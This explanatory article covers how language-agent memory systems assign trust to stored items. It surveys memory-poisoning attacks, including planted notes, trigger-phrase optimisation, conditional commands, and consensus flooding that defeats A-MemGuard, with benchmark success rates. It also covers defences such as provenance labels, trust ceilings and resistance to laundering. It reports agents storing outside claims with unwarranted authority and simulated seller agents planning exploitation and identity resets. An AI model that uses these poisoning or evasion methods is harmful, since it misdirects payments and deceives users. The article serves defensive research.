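# Assigning trust to stored memories in language agents: provenance, retrieval frequency and graph connectivity

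## What agents store, and four meanings of trust

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system. To build on earlier work, the agent needs other software to store that work, and developers call this store the agent's memory. It may hold a user's preferences, facts about a project, turns of old conversations or records of how earlier tasks went. Its contents survive the end of a session (one continuous stretch of conversation or work), which makes the agent more useful but also means that a false item stored in March can still lead the agent to misdirect a payment in September.

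A memory system therefore needs a way to decide how much to trust each memory item, meaning a single fact, note, turn or episode that the agent can retrieve later. Software can easily observe where an item came from, how often the agent retrieves it or encounters the same claim again, and which other items link to it. It is harder to say whether any of this should change how much the system trusts the item, partly because people use "trust" to mean several different things.

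### From a web page to a payment

Suppose a company's purchasing agent is comparing prices online and reads on one web page that a regular supplier's payments now go to account B. The company's own supplier registry lists account A.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, divide the life of a memory item into extraction, storage, retrieval and evolution. At extraction, the model condenses the page into a short note, "supplier's payments go to account B", and the system then stores it. Evolution is later revision, such as merging the note with others into a summary. The summary may well lose the words "according to a web page", which makes outside content look like the company's own knowledge. This step counts as laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026).

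Retrieval happens weeks later, when an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice. The system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compares it with the embeddings of the stored items. An algorithm called the selector picks the best matches and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model reads the note alongside the request and calls the payment tool with account B. Neither the web page nor its author is involved in this second session.

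Suppliers change banks and registries go out of date, so that person may have been honest. No one can tell from the note's wording which account is right.

Agents differ in how stored items reach the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. HERMES, from Nous Research, starts each session by copying its memory into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. In HERMES, the prompt would include the note about account B whatever the employee asked.

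The store can be flat or a graph. A flat store is a list of text records, often with an embedding attached to each. It handles similarity searches well, but Yang and colleagues find it weak at representing how one record bears on another. For example, the note about account B and the registry record about account A are stored as two similar strings. The model may detect that they conflict, but only if both reach its context.

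A graph store keeps items as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Typically the system extracts the entities that a record mentions and links the record to each of them, so the note and the registry record would both link to the supplier's node, and a search from that node would reach both. According to the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a flat log leaves supporting evidence, validity and contradictions implicit, whereas a graph can record them as edges that software can query. Yang and colleagues treat even flat stores as special cases of graphs. In their account, a conversation buffer is a chain, and an embedding store is a graph in which every pair of items has an edge weighted by similarity.

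A drawback of the added structure is that anyone who can get an agent to read a page can attach a note to the supplier's node by naming the supplier on that page. The resulting edge shows that two records concern the same thing, but not that either is correct.

### Poisoning that outlasts the session

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content stored so that the agent relies on it in later sessions. It is related to an older attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) points out that in an application without memory, the damage from an injection ends with the request, because the program then discards the context. In an agent with memory, planted content can take effect later, once it has been stored and matches a query. *What is memory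 poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes a threat analyst's warning that this may happen weeks afterwards, in a conversation the attacker has no connection to. Plainly worded false statements are enough to cut a memory's accuracy badly, even if they contain no instructions.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested how long planted content keeps affecting an agent. Their benchmark has 101 attack tasks in 12 personal-assistant settings. The attacker plants text once, for example in an email or web page, and takes no further part. The researchers then start a fresh agent for each of five later sessions. In 36 of the tasks, the text reaches those sessions through the agent's long-term memory file. GPT-5.4 stored the text in 8.3% of these 36 tasks and acted on it in 8.3% in each of the five sessions. Qwen3-235B stored it in 66.7% and acted on it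 in 38.9% to 47.2%, depending on the session, with no steady decline.

This happens because the file doesn't change, so the model receives practically the same input in each session. The finding is limited because the researchers repeated one follow-up request five times against that unchanged file. Months of real use would bring new notes, summaries and perhaps corrections, and a system that lets old items fade might do better. The experiment does show that nothing removes a bad item by default in agents of this design.

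Early research assumed a more powerful attacker, one who could write directly to an agent's memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues (2024) inserted records into agents' memories and knowledge bases and reached an average attack success rate of at least 80% with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned. Their method searches for trigger phrases that move any query containing them into a compact region of the embedding space, where the agent is nearly certain to retrieve the planted records. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (MINJA, 2025) removed the need for direct access. The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries, worded so that the agent produces the malicious records and stores them itself.

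Real businesses now try something similar for advertising. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, instructing the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The prompts' success varied between assistants. This kind of poisoning is unusual because the false item is itself a statement about whom to trust.

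A more serious case involves a deployed product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Researchers at Cisco found that code from an untrusted project, once a user had approved its installation, could rewrite the agent's memory files. The version they examined loaded the first 200 lines of those files directly into the system prompt. The altered agent advised a user to put a secret access key directly into shared source code and gave no warning. Anthropic has since stopped loading user memories into the system prompt. It also said that users are responsible for vetting the code they bring onto their machines.

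### How content gets in: MPBench

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, published in June 2026, to measure both the write to memory and its later effect. Their attacker is an outsider who cannot see or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model the agent runs. The attacker can only leave content where the agent will come across it.

That content can reach memory through four write channels, which differ in what sets off the write and in what determines the stored text:

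- An explicit instruction, such as "remember that...", appears in the material, and the agent stores what it specifies.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy to save relevant information, and the model judges whether incoming content qualifies.
- Compaction condenses the session's history into memory when the context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

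The note about account B could arrive in any of the first three ways. Compaction is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because no one decided that particular note was worth keeping.

MPBench has 3,240 attack cases in six classes, and 2,997 harmless cases for counting false alarms. In each attack case, the agent performs a task on material that contains planted content. A separate model then checks the memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If the write succeeded, the researchers ask a related question in a new session and check whether the planted item shows up in the agent's response or actions. The table gives the rates of successful writes and later effects as percentages; the "later effect" columns count only cases in which the write succeeded.

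| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: written | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An order to remember something | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Conditional command insertion | An order that takes effect when the user says "yes" or "ok" | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim, repeated in different words | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
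| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement in the form of ordinary knowledge | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| False precedent insertion | A made-up record of a past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step inside a task that becomes a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that end in changed behaviour. For conditional commands, it is about 70% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw. For false facts, which would include the supplier note if someone had forged it, the shares are 27% and about 0.5%. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute it to HERMES's looser policy on what to save, its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, and its automatic copying of memory into every session.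 These features also help an agent with long tasks.

The absolute rates deserve less weight. They come from one open-weight model, and the large differences between models in the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggest that another would give quite different figures. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark also gives the agent the planted content in a block labelled untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool. Other work supports the wider finding that memory designs differ in how exposed they are. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) ran 155 multi-session tasks on five memory systems and found all five susceptible, though the effects varied substantially.

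Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences as filters for incoming content. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard, caught 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1% of harmless material. It detected 84.44% of attacks with tell-tale wording, such as explicit commands, but only 42.50% of those without it. Retraining or adapting the detectors on poisoning data brought little improvement overall. An attack can be worded as an ordinary business sentence, such as "Payments now go to account B", and a filter that checks only the sentence has very little evidence that it is malicious.

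### Relevance, salience, credence and authority

Once a doubtful item is in the store, the system has to handle it by some kind of score. The most influential score comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation in which language models played the inhabitants of a small town. It ranks every stored item by

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

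Recency falls exponentially with the time since the agent last accessed the item. The language model rates the item's importance from 1 to 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the item's embedding and the query's. The system rescales all three to a 0-to-1 range before adding them. In the released code the three weights are all 1, according to the review *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

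Relevance here means how well an item matches the current query. Recency and importance together make up salience, or how readily the system retrieves or keeps an item. In an example with invented figures, the account B note and the registry record both score 0.9 for relevance and 0.7 for importance. The agent used the note this morning, so the note's recency is 1.0. It last looked at the registry record in the spring, so the record's recency is 0.2. The note ranks higher, with a total of 2.6 against 1.8, although the formula doesn't measure whether either account is the right one. Being retrieved also keeps the note's recency high for the next query.

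This is a reasonable enough way to fill a limited context. It causes problems when the system treats whatever it retrieves as established, which *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (2026) describes as "retrieval as adoption". An outdated pharmacopoeia matches a question about a drug very closely, but its advice may be dangerous. Documentation for a withdrawn programming interface is still widespread because people used the interface for years.

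Neither example includes credence, the probability the system assigns to an item being true. Credence can change while everything else about the item stays the same. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, gives the example of a note recording which file defines a program's data loader. After the programmers reorganise the code, the unchanged note is wrong, but semantic search and reuse statistics still rank it highly. Gu concludes that an item must be easy to retrieve before trust in it can be used, but that ease of retrieval is not a reason to trust it. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes a similar mistake by people, saying that companies often take the permanence of an agent's memory for accuracy.

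The reverse combination is just as common. The registry record may be very likely to be true but almost never retrieved, because the company pays this supplier only twice a year. The record is also irrelevant to most questions the agent receives, including most questions about the same supplier, such as when the next delivery is due.

An item's authority is the effect it is allowed to have, which may be none, a contribution to an answer, or an action. Authority differs from credence because a true statement can still be the wrong basis for acting. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool that reports a free time slot. Even if the report is reliable, it gives the agent no grounds for concluding that the user wants to book the slot. Similarly, a person's own statement that they live in Seattle can justify updating their profile, but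 the same statement from a third party, even if correct, should not do so without that person's approval.

How much authority a claim needs depends on its use. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) ranks remembered claims by who would have to comply with them. The lowest level holds descriptions of what a source said or what happened, which nobody has to comply with. The next levels are attributes of a person or thing, then preferences, which bind choices made on the user's behalf, and then rules for future occasions. The highest level holds permissions and decisions about whom to believe. The companies in Microsoft's survey were trying to get content that belonged at the lowest level treated as if it belonged at the highest.

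In the purchasing case, either credence or authority can be high while the other is low. Suppose the page is on the supplier's own website, and an experienced buyer would put the chance that account B is correct at 90%. The company may still insist that only the registry can determine where money goes, in which case the note has high credence but no authority over payments. The agent should then use the note as a reason to ask someone in accounts. The registry record keeps its authority even in the week after the supplier has closed account A, when the record is false. Anthropic's change to Claude Code similarly reduced the authority of the memory files without changing their text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) bases its defence on separating a memory's usefulness from its authority to act.

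Many systems combine some or all of these quantities. Of three coding and assistant agents that Gu compares, only CheetahClaws, Gu's own, keeps a separate confidence value for each item; Claude Code and OpenClaw derive trust implicitly from access patterns. With a single number, an increase made for one reason counts for every purpose. If an item's score rises because the agent used it recently, the item also looks better confirmed and more suitable to act on. Records of what happened do not fix this by themselves. A log may show that the note about account B led to the payment, but *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

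Origin bears on each quantity differently. The system can label an item as coming from the open web without knowing whether it is true, and Karunanidhi states explicitly that an item labelled untrusted may be accurate and one labelled internal may be wrong. The label is therefore a fairly direct guide to authority and a rough one to credence. How much should the label decide when the agent writes down what it read about account B, and should it still count after several rounds of summarising? If the agent then retrieves the note fifty times and no one objects, is there more reason to believe it than on the first day? If a dozen other records come to link to the note, some of them from pages by the same author, should those links make the agent more willing to pay?

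## Setting a trust level when a memory is written

When the purchasing agent saves its note about account B, the memory system can judge the text by the channel that delivered it, its content, and the past conduct of whoever supplied it. An attacker can control the content and the past conduct much more easily than the channel. For example, an attacker who writes a web page chooses every word on it and can publish accurate pages for months beforehand, but cannot easily make the page arrive as a reply from the company's own supplier registry.

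### Recording the channel

The system has to record the channel at the moment of writing, because nobody can recover it from the wording later. For the note about account B, a sufficient record would contain:

- the content, "supplier's payments go to account B";
- the origin, here the open web, with the page's address and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the page's text);
- the writer, here the purchasing agent, which noted down what an unknown outsider had published;
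- the time at which the system accepted the note and, separately, any date the page gives for the change of account;
- the parent items, meaning stored items from which the agent derived this one (none in this case);
- the scope, meaning who can retrieve the note, such as one user or every agent in the company.

Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* uses a short record of each item's content, origin, scope and time, and of what the item may cause. Ouyang and Hou's *MemLineage* (2026) adds the writer, the source's hash and the parent items, and protects the whole record with a cryptographic signature. A valid signature shows which program wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, for example by changing "web" to "registry". However, the agent's signature is just as valid on a note taken from a page with deceptive content.

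Many memory systems settle a conflict in favour of the newer claim, so an attacker can displace a verified fact by putting a future date on a page. To prevent this, Chalef (2026), in *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, written for the memory vendor Zep, recommends storing the date given in the text separately from the date the system accepted the claim, taken from its own clock. A later date in the text does not increase trust in the claim.

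The system can set an initial trust level from a memory's origin. The table compares three designs. One is pkg.go.dev's *guard* (2026), a software package that derives the level from a prefix such as "web:" or "tool:" in the memory's source field.

| Channel | *guard* | Ouyang and Hou | Louck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own instruction | trusted | trusted | may trigger an action |
| The agent's own note | semi-trusted | depends on the parent items | may inform an answer |
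| An authenticated or audited tool | untrusted | semi-trusted | may trigger an action if all its inputs were trusted |
| A web page or other outside document | untrusted | external, the lowest level | may not trigger an action |

The designs agree on how much to trust users and web pages but not tools, because a tool can be anything from a payment registry to a browser. The *guard* package treats all tool output as untrusted, since an outsider may have written the page or file that the tool returns. Under that rule, the registry's record of account A would be trusted no more than the web page about account B. A company that wants its agent to prefer the registry therefore needs a separate trust level for systems of record, the databases it has designated as authoritative.

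A single reply can also combine data from different sources. The registry entry might hold an account number typed in by the accounts department and a free-text message from the supplier. A single label for the whole entry would make the agent trust the account number too little or the message too much. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues for labelling each field, but this helps only if the person who connects the tool supplies meaningful labels.

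A system also needs a rule for memories without a recognised source label. The software documented on pkg.go.dev makes them semi-trusted, which its documentation describes as fail-safe because the software never promotes them to fully trusted. But if a developer forgot to add a web page's prefix, the page would be semi-trusted instead of untrusted. Louck's design treats anything that does not come from a recognised channel as untrusted, which seems the safer default.

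Some systems assign numbers to the tiers. The memory layer that Karunanidhi studied uses 0.0 for untrusted items, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones, 0.85 for privileged ones and 1.0 for the system's own. These values are positions on a scale, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of internal items are true.

### Lower but never higher

The agent itself should not fill in these fields. *ADR-0052* (2026), a design document for an agent framework called Trails, describes an earlier version in which agents did. An agent could store "This library is safe to use" under another agent's name, cite a security audit that never took place and set the confidence to 0.99. The revised design puts a gateway between the agents and the store. The agent supplies the text and suggests a confidence. The gateway takes the writer's identity from the authenticated session and the time from its own clock, and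 then computes

$$\text{stored confidence} = \min(\text{suggested confidence},\ \text{ceiling}).$$

The trust ceiling is 0.3 for an anonymous agent, 0.7 for an authenticated agent with no track record, 0.9 for an established agent, and 1.0 for a human. If an authenticated agent with no track record suggests 0.99, the memory gets 0.7. If it suggests 0.4, the memory gets 0.4.

Karunanidhi's system applies the same rule to channel tiers, so a caller may declare a level below its own but never above it. An honest agent can declare a lower level when it knows it is guessing or passing on what a stranger wrote, and an attacker gains no authority by asking for less. *AIRGuard* (2026) extends the rule to permissions. One step of a task can narrow the task's authority but cannot widen it. The software also ignores any statement of who issued a permission if the statement came from a web page or a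 tool's output, such as the words "issued by your accounts department" on the supplier's page.

A record needs to include a claim's origin as well as its writer. Under the Trails ceilings, the purchasing agent's note about account B could receive 0.7 because the agent is an authenticated writer, even though the claim came from an unknown page. A separate field in the design describes how the gateway verified the source, and the gateway would upgrade this field from "self-reported" to "tool-observed" after seeing the agent fetch the page. This upgrade would confirm only that the agent read the page, not that the page is right.

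Text that comes from the user also needs more than one trust level. *PerMIT* (2026) treats text the user typed as trusted and text they pasted as untrusted. An employee who copies a supplier's page into the conversation is passing on its author's words, probably without having checked them.

### When the channel is not what it seems

All of these labels depend on the system having authenticated the channel. Louck states this assumption openly, and the guarantees in the paper hold only if it is true. In practice, authentication can mean a connection on which both sides prove their identity, access tokens that work for only one recipient, or signed replies from tools.

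Suppose a thief steals a clerk's login and enters account B in the registry. The record arrives through the proper channel with a valid signature and receives the top trust level because, as Chalef observes, a compromised account is still an authenticated account. Louck's design requires two independent trusted sources before a value from untrusted memory can determine a payment, and Louck presents this as a limit on the damage from one compromised channel. But the published procedure applies this test only to values from untrusted memory, so an account number taken directly from the compromised registry would skip it. Louck does name a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

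Even a correct label records only how the information reached the agent. *Write-Side Custody* (2026) gives the example of a record, found on a vendor's marketing page, stating that the vendor is approved for regulated workloads. Only the security team can grant that approval, so the software discards the record, even if the statement is true. This is a sound rule about authority, but it also loses information. The note about account B may be the first sign that the supplier has changed banks, so it is better to store the note without letting it affect payments.

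Showing the label to the model is also not enough, so software outside the model has to enforce the trust level. AAIF's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* cites tests by Shub Argha at Arcade.dev in which a one-sentence warning that stored context came from another agent cut one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

### What the text can reveal

The *guard* package searches text for invisible characters, control codes that make text display in a different order from the one stored, and familiar injection phrases. It rejects untrusted content that contains any of these. It allows the phrases in content from the user or the agent's own runs, because a legitimate note about an attack may quote one. The character checks are reliable, but translating or encoding a phrase is enough to get it past the filter.

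A plain falsehood, such as a forged supplier note, contains nothing that such checks can detect. In one of Karunanidhi's examples, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted memory is a short, polite exchange that gives the number as 15. To catch the error, a checker would already have to know the right number, which would make the memory unnecessary. Karunanidhi's screening pipeline rejected none of 360 such items.

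Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried to do better by combining several checks into one score. Their agent answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and keeps past questions and their solutions as examples. The attacks are meant to make the agent treat one patient's identifier as another's, for instance by stating that a record has moved.

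A guard built on the same model as the agent first screens the question for suspicious keywords and, if needed, examines its meaning. After the agent answers, the guard assesses whether the code is safe and relevant to the question and whether the answer is correct. These assessments produce a score, which the memory module then adjusts. The module compares the answer with the dataset's answer key, can rerun the code in an isolated environment, and looks for phrases typical of a redirected identifier. Only items with a high final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, enter memory. At retrieval, the system lowers each item's score according to its age, drops items below a threshold, applies the phrase filter again and ranks the rest by a combination of similarity and trust.

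The researchers ran 101 attack queries with each of two models. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate items reached the memory module, with scores from 0 to 0.4 and a mean of about 0.28. The module rejected all of them, including the harmless ones, so the memory was free of poison only because it was empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the module scored 151 candidates. It rejected 69, which scored between 0.28 and 0.40, and stored 82, all with a perfect 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were attacks. The researchers identified them by the marker "Knowledge:", which is on the keyword list of their own input filter, so a match on the list was evidently not enough to stop a write.

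Sunil and colleagues conclude that such systems need carefully calibrated thresholds, but calibration would not have solved the problem in these runs. No candidate in either run scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so every threshold in that gap would have produced the same decisions, and a lower one would have admitted more. The scoring also used an answer key, which a working hospital would not have for new questions. They also call the result a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter", which is a better description because the model gave top scores to convincing text, and the attacker wrote the text to be convincing.

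### Comparing an item with its neighbours

An agent can judge a memory's content without knowing the correct answer by checking whether it agrees with other memories. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this when the agent retrieves memories, so it corrects the initial trust level rather than setting it.

For each query, the agent retrieves several items, four in the main experiments. The model works out how it would respond using each item alone and condenses each line of reasoning into a chain, such as "invoice → pay to → account A". A judge model drafts the plan that most of the chains share, then marks the chains that differ from it. The system removes the items that produced those chains and keeps the chains in a separate store of "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles a lesson, the model has to revise the plan before acting.

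On a medical-records agent, the check cut AgentPoison's success rate at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The end-to-end rate, which counts attacks that changed the final result, fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. The reductions were smaller on a general question-answering task, where the end-to-end rate in one configuration fell only from 48% to 43%. The check also raised token use on the medical task from about 3,600 to 7,800. Accuracy on harmless medical questions dropped from 83.0% to 71.3% with GPT-4o-mini and one of the two retrievers, but it rose in several other configurations.

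Wei and colleagues assume that most stored records are harmless. Under that assumption, their method is well supported, including by the attack experiments of Sunil and colleagues, who used no consensus check. When they put six legitimate records into memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to under 7%. But when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the rate rose to 38%, because more of the attacker's records were retrieved. A-MemGuard showed the opposite trend, with the end-to-end attack success rate falling from 42% to 4% when the agent retrieved eight items instead of two. Retrieving more records makes a vote more reliable only if the additional records are mostly sound.

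An attacker who knows this can try to make forged entries the majority. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails against an attack named FARMA, which floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another. If three of the four retrieved items named account B, the registry record would be in the minority, and A-MemGuard would add the correct account to its store of lessons as a past mistake. An honest supplier that has just changed banks has the same problem, because on the first day its true statement contradicts every older record.

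### Should trust fade with age?

Sunil and colleagues expected time decay to repair a poisoned memory by gradually reducing the influence of old attacks. Neither of their runs tested this. The first stored no items, and in the second the simulated filter kept all 82 items because their trust scores were still 1.0.

The idea has a flaw that more testing would not remove. A simple decay rule halves an item's score every $h$ years, so that after $a$ years a starting score $T_0$ has become

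$$T(a) = T_0 \cdot 2^{-a/h}.$$

With a half-life of one year and a cutoff of 0.5, both invented for illustration, a planted note that starts at 1.0 stays usable for a year. The registry record of account A, entered three years ago with the same starting score, has fallen to 0.125 and is no longer usable. If the store holds both that record and a note written yesterday, the rule gives the note the higher score, whoever wrote it.

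Age does matter when the facts themselves can change. If suppliers of this kind change banks at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and a record had probability $p_0$ of being right when it was entered, the probability that it is still right after $a$ years is $p_0 e^{-\lambda a}$. With one change every ten years on average and $p_0 = 0.99$, a three-year-old record has about a 73% chance of being right. A date of birth has a rate of zero, so a single rate for the whole memory will be wrong for most of it. Confidence that a record is current falls with age, which is a reason to query the registry again, but not to doubt the registry's honesty or to favor account B in particular.

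Long survival is poor evidence that a memory is reliable. *ADR-0052* quarantines shared items from low-trust agents and can release them automatically after seven days without a correction. Quarantined items appear only in searches meant for reviewers, so a week without corrections may just mean that no reviewer opened the queue.

### The writer's record

Data about a memory's writer provides evidence that the text alone doesn't contain. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) is based on the observation that coordinated attacks show up in the metadata of writes, which content checks ignore. Other systems keep a running score for each writer.

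Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory shared by several agents in which each agent has a trust score $t$, starting at 1.0. Every signal about its behaviour changes the score:

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \frac{\delta}{1 + 0.01\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number of signals the agent has produced so far and $\delta$ is the size of the new one. Consistent writes earn 0.01, a verified recall 0.015 and a low error rate 0.02. Contradictory writes cost 0.02, an unusual burst of activity 0.025 and flagged content 0.03. Below 0.3, the agent can no longer write or delete. Each memory also stores the writer's score at the time of writing.

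Penalties are larger than rewards, so an agent loses trust more easily than it gains it. But the denominator shrinks every change as the agent's history grows. Suppose an agent with a trust score of 1.0 starts to contradict stored facts and gives no other signals. The formula puts its score below 0.3 after about 42 contradictory writes if the agent is new, about 84 if it has 100 earlier signals, and about 460 if it has 1,000. An agent that has behaved well for longer can therefore do more damage before the system blocks it.

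Bhardwaj's experiments do not test this formula directly, because they used a different calculation, a Bayesian estimate that starts at 0.667. Each agent performed 200 operations. When one of ten agents wrote poisoned memories throughout, its score ended at 0.048, while the honest agents averaged 0.946. In the sleeper test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then injected contradictory content, and its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249. The system would therefore have blocked it at some point during the second 100 operations, but its first false memory would have been stored with the high trust score the agent had built up. The signal also depends on contradictions with stored records, so it would miss a false account number for a new supplier, which is enough to commit fraud.

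Language models can plan such a betrayal unprompted. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) probed the intentions of simulated sellers in a market where buyers could rely only on reputation. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when reputation no longer mattered, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. These were plans in a simulation, not completed frauds, but the plan to return under a new identity applies directly to memory. If new agents start with a trust level of 1.0, a blocked agent has a strong incentive to register again. Removing that incentive requires either giving newcomers a low trust level or making identities hard to obtain.

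*ADR-0052* takes the first course with its ceilings and also reduces trust in an agent according to how often others have corrected it. It multiplies trust by one minus the share of the agent's facts that were corrected, with a floor of 0.5. An agent with 20 corrections to 100 facts gets a multiplier of 0.8, and one whose facts were all corrected still gets 0.5. A count of corrections misses errors that nobody noticed. A rival could also lower an agent's trust by issuing baseless corrections, so the production settings let an agent correct another's facts only if it has a reviewer's role.

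### What may raise a level

A dishonest writer can choose an item's wording and claimed date, and can build up a run of good behaviour. A system can safely let these signals lower an item's trust level, because an invisible character, a conflict with the registry or a history of corrections is a reason for caution whatever the channel. They should not raise the level above the ceiling set by the item's channel, because an attacker could then gain trust by supplying more of them. A good record can at most restore the level that a bad record lowered. These limits apply to an item's authority. If a system tracks credence separately, it may reasonably let a source's long record of accuracy change that estimate.

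Raising a memory's authority requires evidence from outside the writer's control. *PerMIT* allows the user's acceptance to serve as this evidence if the software first shows them the stored text word for word. The software then writes a new, trusted item and leaves the untrusted original unchanged. An automatic check can also provide the evidence if, as *Causality Laundering* recommends, it runs outside the language model and approves a particular value rather than everything from a source.

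A memory's trust level can also be based on the result of the task it records. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's judgement of each past task with the memory of it and uses that judgement in later retrieval, merging and archiving. It outperformed the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on the web tasks of WebArena. How much trust a task's result can justify depends on what the verifier checked. If it checked only that the bank accepted a transfer to account B, its approval shows that the account exists, but not whether the supplier owns it.

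In the purchasing case, the note about account B starts at the lowest tier because it came from the open web, however clean its wording. Ten years of accuracy on the supplier's own site could raise the note's credence but not its authority. Pasting the page into the conversation would not raise its tier either. An employee who types "they've moved to account B" after a phone call puts the claim into a trusted channel. That may be enough to decide where to deliver the goods, but the company can still accept bank details only from the registry, as Chalef recommends, with the payment software fetching the account from the system of record each time. While the agent holds the invoice, someone in accounts can call the supplier on a known number, confirm the change and update the registry. The new record of account B then has the authority to direct a payment, and the old note stays at its original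 level.

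## Keeping the origin label through summaries, tools and merges

The purchasing agent's note about account B starts with an "untrusted" label, but the note is unlikely to stay in its original form. Memory systems condense old notes into summaries, merge near-duplicates and pass stored values to tools, which return them in a new format. Each of these steps creates a new item, and the software must assign it a trust level.

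### How a claim loses its label

Louck distinguishes three ways a claim can be laundered: the agent restates it in its own words, a trusted tool returns it, or an attacker plants several copies that look like agreement between sources. Planted copies work only if the system counts them as separate sources, whereas restatement and tool output are part of an agent's normal work.

Suppose the agent summarizes its notes on the supplier at the end of the week. The web note becomes part of a longer sentence: "Supplier delivers to the north warehouse, expects payment on the first of the month and uses account B." Because the agent wrote the summary, the *guard* package would treat it as semi-trusted, a level above the web page that the note came from.

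The claim can also pass through a tool. Suppose the agent enters account B in the company's accounting software to prepare a draft payment, and the software returns "Draft payment created: supplier, account B." If the agent saves that output, the store now contains account B in a message from an authenticated internal system. The message is genuine, but the software has only repeated the number the agent entered.

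Agents also lose origin labels when there is no attacker. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta. They tested 350 claims that the user had never stated or approved. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some of these claims with more authority than their source allowed, and in the remaining combination it stored none of them. On average, the models stored 17.8% of the claims with too much authority, stored 8.2% at the right level and left out the other 74.0%. About two thirds of the stored claims therefore had too much authority.

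Better instructions reduce the share of upgraded claims but don't eliminate them. When the researchers marked each claim so that the models would store it, 55.8% of claims were upgraded. The share fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* reports even higher rates for six small open-weight models whose instructions did not mention sources. In scenarios based on the AgentDojo benchmark, 95.8% to 100% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something close to a confirmation. With one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, 99.0% of the memories had this fault but only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action in the test, so a low attack rate does not show that memories are labelled correctly.

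A related failure affects permissions. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, describe an approver who lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing record still lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model copies that category into its memory of the permission, so a later order for refreshments looks authorised. When models updated a structured memory session by session, the memory wrongly showed up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted, and an agent acting on it carried out such requests in 99.0% of trials. An origin label would not catch all of these errors, because a permission with the correct source can still have the wrong scope.

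### When a defence is malleable

Louck gives a formal definition of the weakness that laundering exploits. The trust levels form an order, untrusted < agent < trusted, and a defence $D$ assigns a level $D(x)$ to every item $x$. Let $\tau$ be any sequence of laundering steps, none of which involves real consent from the user or a trusted party. The defence is malleable if, for some item and some sequence,

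$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x).$$

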